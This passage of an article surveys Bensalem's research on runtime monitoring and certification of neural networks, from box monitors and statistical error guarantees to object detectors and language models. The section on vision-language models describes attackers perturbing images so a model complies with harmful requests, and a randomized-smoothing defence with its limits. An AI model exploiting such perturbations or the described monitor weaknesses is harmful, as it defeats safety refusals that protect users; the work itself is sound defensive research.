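FuzzOD needs a second source of information about the scene. Bensalem's own group worked on monitors that use only the network's neurons. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) introduced one such type of monitor, and *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021), which received FOCETA funding, extended it.

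To build such a monitor, engineers run the trained network on known examples and record the values of the neurons in one of its last layers. Each example becomes a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. An algorithm then groups points that lie close together, and for each group the monitor stores the lowest and highest value of every neuron. These ranges form a box around the group. If the point for a new input falls outside every box, the monitor warns that the input may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the network's training data.

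Wu and colleagues gave an example with two neurons and five recorded points: (0.1, 1.0), (0.1, 0.5), (0.2, 0.8), (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2). A single box around all five runs from 0.1 to 1.0 in one direction and from 0.2 to 1.0 in the other. Most of this box is empty, and a new input at (0.5, 0.6) would pass although it is not close to any recorded point. If one small box holds the first three points and another holds the last two, the new input falls outside both. To measure the difference, Wu and colleagues divided the large box into 25 equal cells. The two small boxes touch only seven, or 28%.

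The best box size is a compromise, since large boxes accept unfamiliar inputs and very small boxes reject harmless inputs. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) also notes this imprecision and describes a variant that accepts an input even if the values of a few neurons are out of range.

Wu and colleagues' main change was to learn from the network's mistakes as well. For each class, they built one set of boxes from inputs the network classified correctly and another from inputs it wrongly assigned to that class. The monitor accepts a new decision if the values fall only in boxes of correct decisions, marks it as uncertain if they fall in boxes of both kinds, and otherwise rejects it. Where the two kinds overlap, engineers can try smaller boxes. If the overlap remains, the network does not separate its right and wrong decisions at that layer, which is useful for its designers to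 know.

The boxes are a form of abstraction, as in Bensalem's work of the 1990s, but provide less certainty. InVeSt's abstract models covered every state a program could reach, whereas a box covers only the examples engineers recorded. The network may still be wrong about a new input that falls among those it handled correctly, and the boxes alone do not show how often this happens.

### The statistical guarantee

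The 2023 paper, which Bensalem wrote with Cheng, Huang, Wei Huang, Changshun Wu and Xingyu Zhao, proposes a way to put a limit on this. It is the fullest statement of his views on machine learning from these years. The six argued that no existing method provides the guarantee a safety-critical system needs. Proof does not scale to large networks, and testing can find faults but cannot show that none remain. The usual measures of thoroughness, such as the share of neurons the tests activate, are only weakly related to the number of faults found.

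Engineers can sometimes argue that a conventional program is "possibly perfect", meaning that it may contain no faults. Bensalem and his co-authors thought this unlikely for any neural network used in the real world, because failures are too easy to find. They therefore sought a guarantee for the network and a box monitor together. A monitor that rejected every input would make the network safe but useless, so the aim was to reject as few inputs as possible while keeping the errors that get through below a known limit.

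They write this guarantee as

P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ.

Here err is the true error rate, the probability that the component is wrong about an input drawn at random from those it will receive in operation. Engineers cannot observe this rate directly, so they estimate it from a sample. ε is the highest error rate they will accept, and δ limits the risk that an unrepresentative sample leads them to the wrong conclusion. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, they can be more than 95% confident that the component's true error rate is at most 1%.

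The paper suggests Hoeffding's inequality as one tool for calculating such a limit. For n independent samples, the probability that the true error rate exceeds the observed one by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). For t = 0.01 and a probability of 0.05, n has to be ln(20) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 15,000. If a network makes 75 errors on 15,000 samples, its observed error rate is 0.5%, and its true rate is below 1.5% with 95% confidence. Reducing the margin from 1 percentage point to 0.1 requires a hundred times as many samples, about 1.5 million.

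Ruling out rare failures takes many samples, even when none of them fails. About 300 samples without an error are enough to show, at the same confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million error-free samples. The estimate of billions of test kilometres comes from similar arithmetic.

Bensalem and his co-authors proposed calculating, for each box, a limit on how often the verdict is wrong for inputs inside it. They also proposed a separate limit for the whole monitor on how often it misjudges whether an input belongs in the boxes it can rely on. They left combining these limits into one guarantee for the component to future work, and they reported no experiments in this paper. Bensalem's group later tested monitors on newer models.

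A simple way to combine the limits for the boxes would be to add up the risks that each one is wrong, but this takes a lot of data. With 100 boxes and a 5% risk for each, the total exceeds 100%, so there is no guarantee. To be 95% confident in all the limits at once, engineers would need 99.95% confidence in each. With a margin of 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 38,000 samples per box, or 3.8 million in all.

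These samples must also be new. Engineers draw a box of correct decisions around cases that the network got right, so they will find no errors among those same cases, whatever the true error rate. Some statistical methods allow for this reuse of data, but they need more samples as the number of neurons grows.

More fundamentally, the calculation assumes independent samples from the same mix of situations that the system will meet in operation. Successive frames of a video are not independent, because they show nearly the same scene. If no animals appear in the sample but some wander into the car park later, the calculated limit no longer applies. The monitor may notice the animals, as FuzzOD did, but any figure for how reliably it does so depends on the same assumption. Retraining the detector changes the values of its neurons, so engineers have to rebuild the boxes and collect new evidence.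 The guarantee does not by itself achieve FOCETA's aim of avoiding complete re-verification.

An average can also hide a systematic failure. Suppose a detector misses every person in a wheelchair, and such people appear in one of every 500 images. These misses add only 0.2 percentage points to its overall error rate, so the detector could still meet a limit of 1%.

### From the component to the whole system

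The 2023 paper analyzes both the learned component and the whole system, because limits on a detector's errors matter only through what the car does with the detector's output. Studying the component alone can miss dangers that arise when it interacts with other parts.

The authors propose to write the system's requirements in temporal logic, a language for describing how a system behaves over time, and to insert the statistical limits wherever a requirement depends on perception. If perception fails independently of the other components, one error rate for all future inputs is enough. If failures tend to occur together, the analysis needs a separate limit for the current input. For example, a wet floor might confuse the camera with reflections and also lengthen the braking distance, making the detector least reliable when the car needed the most warning.

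Bensalem and his co-authors acknowledged that a statistical guarantee is weaker than a proof that failures never happen. They accepted it because they considered such a proof infeasible in practice when the environment is so uncertain. Training may also be unable to remove some of the error, since no network can agree with two people who would label the same image differently. The authors also mentioned an intermediate guarantee, a proof that failures are absent with a certain probability, but they knew of no practical method for making it tight enough.

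They ended the paper by contrasting two views of safety. In the "binary" view, engineers work out exactly what a system can and cannot do, and operate it with confidence within those limits. The authors thought this view might hold mainly for traditional systems, whose behaviour is fairly simple and predictable. They favoured the "probabilistic" view, in which engineers estimate from observed data how likely each outcome is and manage the remaining risk.

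This differs considerably from Bensalem's work with BIP, in which a system could not break a rule written as a connector. FOCETA still used such rules. The Safety Shield can enforce a definite rule about when the car must stop, but this protects a pedestrian only if the detector or its monitor has registered them.

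## Monitoring and certifying newer AI models, 2024 to 2026

After FOCETA, Bensalem and his co-authors applied their monitors to object detectors and then to models that generate text. The affiliation on his papers also changed. At least three papers since June 2025 list him at CSX-AI, a company in Grenoble, and his co-author Changshun Wu at the Université Grenoble Alpes. Bensalem's university page still listed him as a professor in July 2026, but it also listed FOCETA and three other finished projects as current, so it is unclear whether he still works for the university. It is also unclear what CSX-AI does and what post he holds there.

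CSX-AI is one of five small and medium-sized companies in RobustifAI, a European project on the robustness of generative AI (models that produce new text, images or other content). According to TU Wien Informatics' *RobustifAI Launch!* (2025), the project began on 1 June 2025, will run for three years and has a total budget of €9.3 million. It was one of three projects selected from 131 proposals. SGS's *CertX Selected for the EU's EUR 7.3 Million RobustifAI Project* (2025) gives a lower budget, perhaps because it counts only the EU's contribution.

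CORDIS lists the project's coordinator in Liverpool. Masaryk University's *Robustifying Generative AI Through Human-Centric Integration of Neural and Symbolic Methods* names Xiaowei Huang, Bensalem's co-author since FOCETA, as the person responsible at the University of Liverpool. The Université Grenoble Alpes is not among the 18 partners, so Bensalem's link to the project appears to be through CSX-AI. The company's task in the project is unclear.

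RobustifAI focuses on systems in which people, computers and machines interact, because mistakes there can cause physical harm. Its partners plan to build human needs into the models, combine neural networks with symbolic techniques such as explicit rules, and let systems adapt to changing surroundings and users. Siemens leads the work on applications, which *New Horizon Europe project RobustifAI* (2025) lists as autonomous vehicles, service robots and cybersecurity. CertX, a subsidiary of the certification company SGS, is the main assessor.

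### False detections in images

An object detector learns to find a fixed list of things, such as cars and pedestrians, and when it meets something else, it often reports one of the listed classes with high confidence. In 2024 Bensalem's group published BAM, a version of its box monitor that examines each object a detector reports and discards those whose neuron values fall outside the boxes. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (2025), Wu, He and colleagues, including Bensalem, Huang and Chih-Hong Cheng, investigated why BAM and similar filters let so many false detections through. A shorter version, on the YOLO family of fast detectors, appeared at a robotics conference in 2025, and a journal accepted the longer one for 2026.

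Researchers usually test a filter by adjusting it until it accepts 95% of familiar objects, then measuring how many unfamiliar objects it also accepts. On one widely used test set, BAM accepted 53% of the unfamiliar objects and its closest competitor 54%, while five other filters accepted between 68% and 93%.

Part of the problem was the test, which used 1,852 images that were supposed to contain no familiar objects. Wu and colleagues searched them with another detector, trained on more than 500 classes, and found 220 familiar objects in 104 of the images. If a detector correctly reports a car in one of these images, the test counts it as a false detection. Such objects made up about 13% of one tested detector's detections and 14% of the other's, and raised their measured error rates by about 10 and 6 percentage points, respectively.

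The images used to adjust the filters had the opposite fault, with unfamiliar objects in about 17% of the images in one collection and 9% in the other. When a filter rightly rejects an unfamiliar object, such as a camel, the procedure counts this as the wrongful rejection of a familiar one, so researchers have to loosen the filter to stay within the 5% allowance. They also have to loosen it when familiar objects look unusual, such as birds with rare shapes or colours. Without these images, the share of unfamiliar objects that BAM accepted fell from 53% to a still high 45%, so the filters are better than the published results suggested.

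Wu and colleagues then changed the detector itself. A detector in effect first decides whether part of an image contains an object at all, and then which class the object belongs to. The researchers collected about 2,000 images of things that resemble the familiar classes but do not belong to them. They continued training the detector on these images and its original data, teaching it to treat the new objects as background.

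They tested the result on two new sets of 1,000 images, one with objects similar to the familiar classes and one with very different content. The table shows the combined false detections on both sets for two YOLO detectors, one trained on driving scenes and one on everyday objects. The filter here is KNN, which compares an object's neuron values with those of the nearest known examples.

| Detector trained on | Original | Filter only | Retraining only | Both |
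|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving scenes (BDD-100K) | 1,367 | 734 | 218 | 127 |
| Everyday objects (PASCAL-VOC) | 1,386 | 617 | 457 | 194 |

For driving scenes, retraining alone removed 84% of the false detections and the filter alone 46%. Together they removed 91%, a reduction that is attributed to retraining in the paper's abstract. The detector's accuracy on familiar objects fell by only about 1 percentage point. The method also worked on two detectors with different designs, and the reductions across all three ranged from 72% to 91%. Wu and colleagues seem to have chosen which stage of the retrained network to use partly by its results on unfamiliar images. If these were the same images used for testing, the figures may be somewhat too favourable.

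Retraining also has a drawback for a system that must detect unfamiliar objects. If an animal walks in front of a car, the original detector might mistake it for a pedestrian, and the car would brake. The retrained detector may report nothing. BAM cannot help in that case because it examines only objects the detector reports. The car would need a monitor with its own source of information, such as FuzzOD.

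Bensalem's dblp entry also lists a short 2025 conference paper with Wu, Wendi Ding and Huang, *Out-of-Distribution Detectors: Not Yet Primed for Practical Deployment*. If the title is right about filters such as BAM and KNN, an object detector's safety cannot depend on them, and reducing false detections in the object detector itself becomes more important. The YOLO results support this, since the filter alone left about half of the errors. It was still useful as a second layer, removing about 42% of the false detections that remained after retraining on driving scenes.

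In *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (2023), Cheng, Wu, Harald Ruess and Bensalem had already argued that the field lacked a rigorous way to develop and verify out-of-distribution detectors. Many of these detectors are themselves learned, so engineers who add one to a network have a second learned component to justify.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), who do not belong to Bensalem's circle, went further in *Position*, arguing that detectors relying on the internal features or the uncertainty of a network trained only on familiar data answer the wrong question, and that there is no simple fix. The objection applies to box monitors. A network that has learned only to tell cars from lorries may produce the same neuron values for a fairground ride as for a lorry, so that the ride falls inside the lorry's box. Retraining on unfamiliar objects partly answers the objection, because the network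 no longer learns from familiar data alone, but 2,000 images can represent only a few of the things a camera may encounter.

### Certifying vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt, and answers in text. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but an attacker can make small changes to the image that cause the model to comply. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), Seferis, Wu and colleagues, including Bensalem and Cheng, looked for a way to guarantee that no sufficiently small change to a given image can have this effect. The work received funding from RobustifAI.

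They adapted randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had developed for image classifiers in 2019. The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and lets the classifier vote on them. A small change to the original shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot overturn a clear majority. If the winning class has probability p, the result is safe from any change smaller than

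R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. The certified radius R is a straight-line distance between two images, each treated as a list of pixel values. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64.

Engineers have to estimate p from a sample. If 100 noisy copies all give the same answer, the engineers can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 93.3%, which gives a radius of 0.75. If 1,000 copies agree, the bound on p rises to 99.3% and the radius to 1.23. These distances are small for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has about 150,000 colour values. If each value runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.75 covers a change of about 0.2% in every value, or larger changes in fewer of them.

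A vote needs a limited number of classes, but a generative model can word the same refusal in many different ways. Seferis and colleagues therefore used a second model, which they called an oracle, to sort the answers into classes such as harmful and harmless. If the generative model controls a robot, the classes can be the robot's commands, such as opening its gripper or driving forward slowly. For open questions, the oracle compares each new answer with the earlier ones and counts answers with the same meaning together.

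The oracle will sometimes be wrong. Let ε be its error rate, p the true share of harmless answers and q the share it labels harmless. Then

q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε, so p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

If q is 90% and ε is 5%, the true share is 94.4%. Random mistakes pull a vote towards an even split, so the real majority is larger than the apparent one. Seferis and colleagues proved that engineers who don't know ε can use q in place of the true share, as long as ε is below 50% and q is above 50%. The certified radius is then smaller than it could be, but still valid.

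The proof assumes that the oracle makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate. A real one might miss harmful answers more often than it rejects harmless ones. Suppose only 45% of the answers are harmless, and the oracle labels all of these correctly but also labels a fifth of the harmful ones as harmless. It then labels 56% of the answers as harmless, and the vote gives the wrong result even though it is wrong about only 11% of them. Engineers would therefore need to measure the two error rates separately.

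Cost was the other obstacle. Randomized smoothing normally takes 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies per image, which is impractical for a large model that writes its answers word by word. Seferis and colleagues derived a formula for what is lost by using fewer. With n copies, the average radius as a share of the ideal one is approximately

1 − 1.64 z / √n,

where z depends on the required confidence and is 3.29 in their experiments. The formula gives 46% of the ideal radius for 100 copies, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000. It assumes that the winning class nearly always has a probability of at least 70%.

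They tested this on LLaVA 1.6, an openly available vision-language model, with Google's Gemma 2 as the oracle and a set of harmful requests from an earlier study of image attacks. On average, the radius with 100 copies was about 60% of the radius with 1,000 and about half the radius with 10,000, close to the formula's predictions. On four graphics processors, certification took about 1.6 seconds with up to 50 copies, 2.8 seconds with 100 and 38 seconds with 1,000. They plotted results for four requests, one of which received no certificate because the model's answers to it were mostly harmful.

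According to Seferis and colleagues, using a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual number of samples causes minimal loss. But halving the radius is a considerable loss if an attacker can make changes that only the larger radius would cover. The share of cases with a correct, certified result fell less than the radius did, by about 15% between 10,000 samples and 100. The guarantee also covers only the majority vote, so a system must produce and sort all the answers each time to have this protection.

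Unlike the statistical guarantee Bensalem and his co-authors proposed in 2023, this one does not depend on test samples that represent future operation. Engineers generate the noise themselves, so the samples are independent and have the right distribution by design. However, the guarantee covers only a single image and its close neighbours, so it does not show how the model will handle a different scene.

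It also leaves the prompt's text unprotected, although attackers can change that too. A little random noise is easy to add to a pixel but has no obvious equivalent for a sentence, where changing one word can reverse the meaning. Seferis and colleagues left this problem open.

### Language models

For text, Bensalem and his co-authors returned to box monitors. Companies often fine-tune a general language model by training it further on examples from one subject. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small number of added parameters. The fine-tuned model may still answer questions on other subjects, confidently and wrongly. In *LoRA-BAM*, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025) built boxes around the values that the training questions produce in the added layers, so that the monitor can reject questions on other subjects.

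A box that fits the training questions tightly also rejects paraphrases of them. The researchers therefore widened each box in proportion to how much the values inside it varied. They also changed the fine-tuning so that a question and its paraphrase produce similar values.

They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, on medical entrance exam questions and tested the monitor on 100 questions from each of five other subjects. It rejected 95% of the questions on law, 91% on nutrition, 84% on computer science, 58% on biology and 55% on anatomy. An established method that measures distance from the average training question did slightly better on law, at 96%, but rejected only 35% of the questions on nutrition and 25% on anatomy. The box monitor also wrongly rejected fewer paraphrased medical questions, 3% compared with 7%.

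Much of this improvement came from the change to the fine-tuning. Wu and Duan's group acknowledged that they had tried only one small model and few random starting points. They also measured whether the monitor recognised a change of subject, not whether the model's answers were wrong. A model trained for medical exams may well be able to answer questions on anatomy, and rejecting those questions would make it less useful without making it safer.

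Bensalem also contributed to two long surveys of language-model safety in *Artificial Intelligence Review*. The first, from 2024, has 17 authors, with Huang as lead author, and examines the models' safety and trustworthiness from the standpoint of verification and validation. The second, from 2025, has 12 authors, with Yi Dong first and Huang last, and covers safeguards for the models. Because each survey has so many authors, neither is good evidence of Bensalem's own opinions.

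He has continued to work on systems that engineers can model explicitly. In 2025 he published a paper with several former FOCETA partners on an anaesthesia controller, and also published on drones that help lift loads. A 2026 article with Abdelhakim Baouya, Brahim Hamid and Otmane Aït Mohamed analyses the dependability of satellites that carry out maintenance manoeuvres together. It uses stochastic games, models whose outcome depends on both chance and the choices of several participants.
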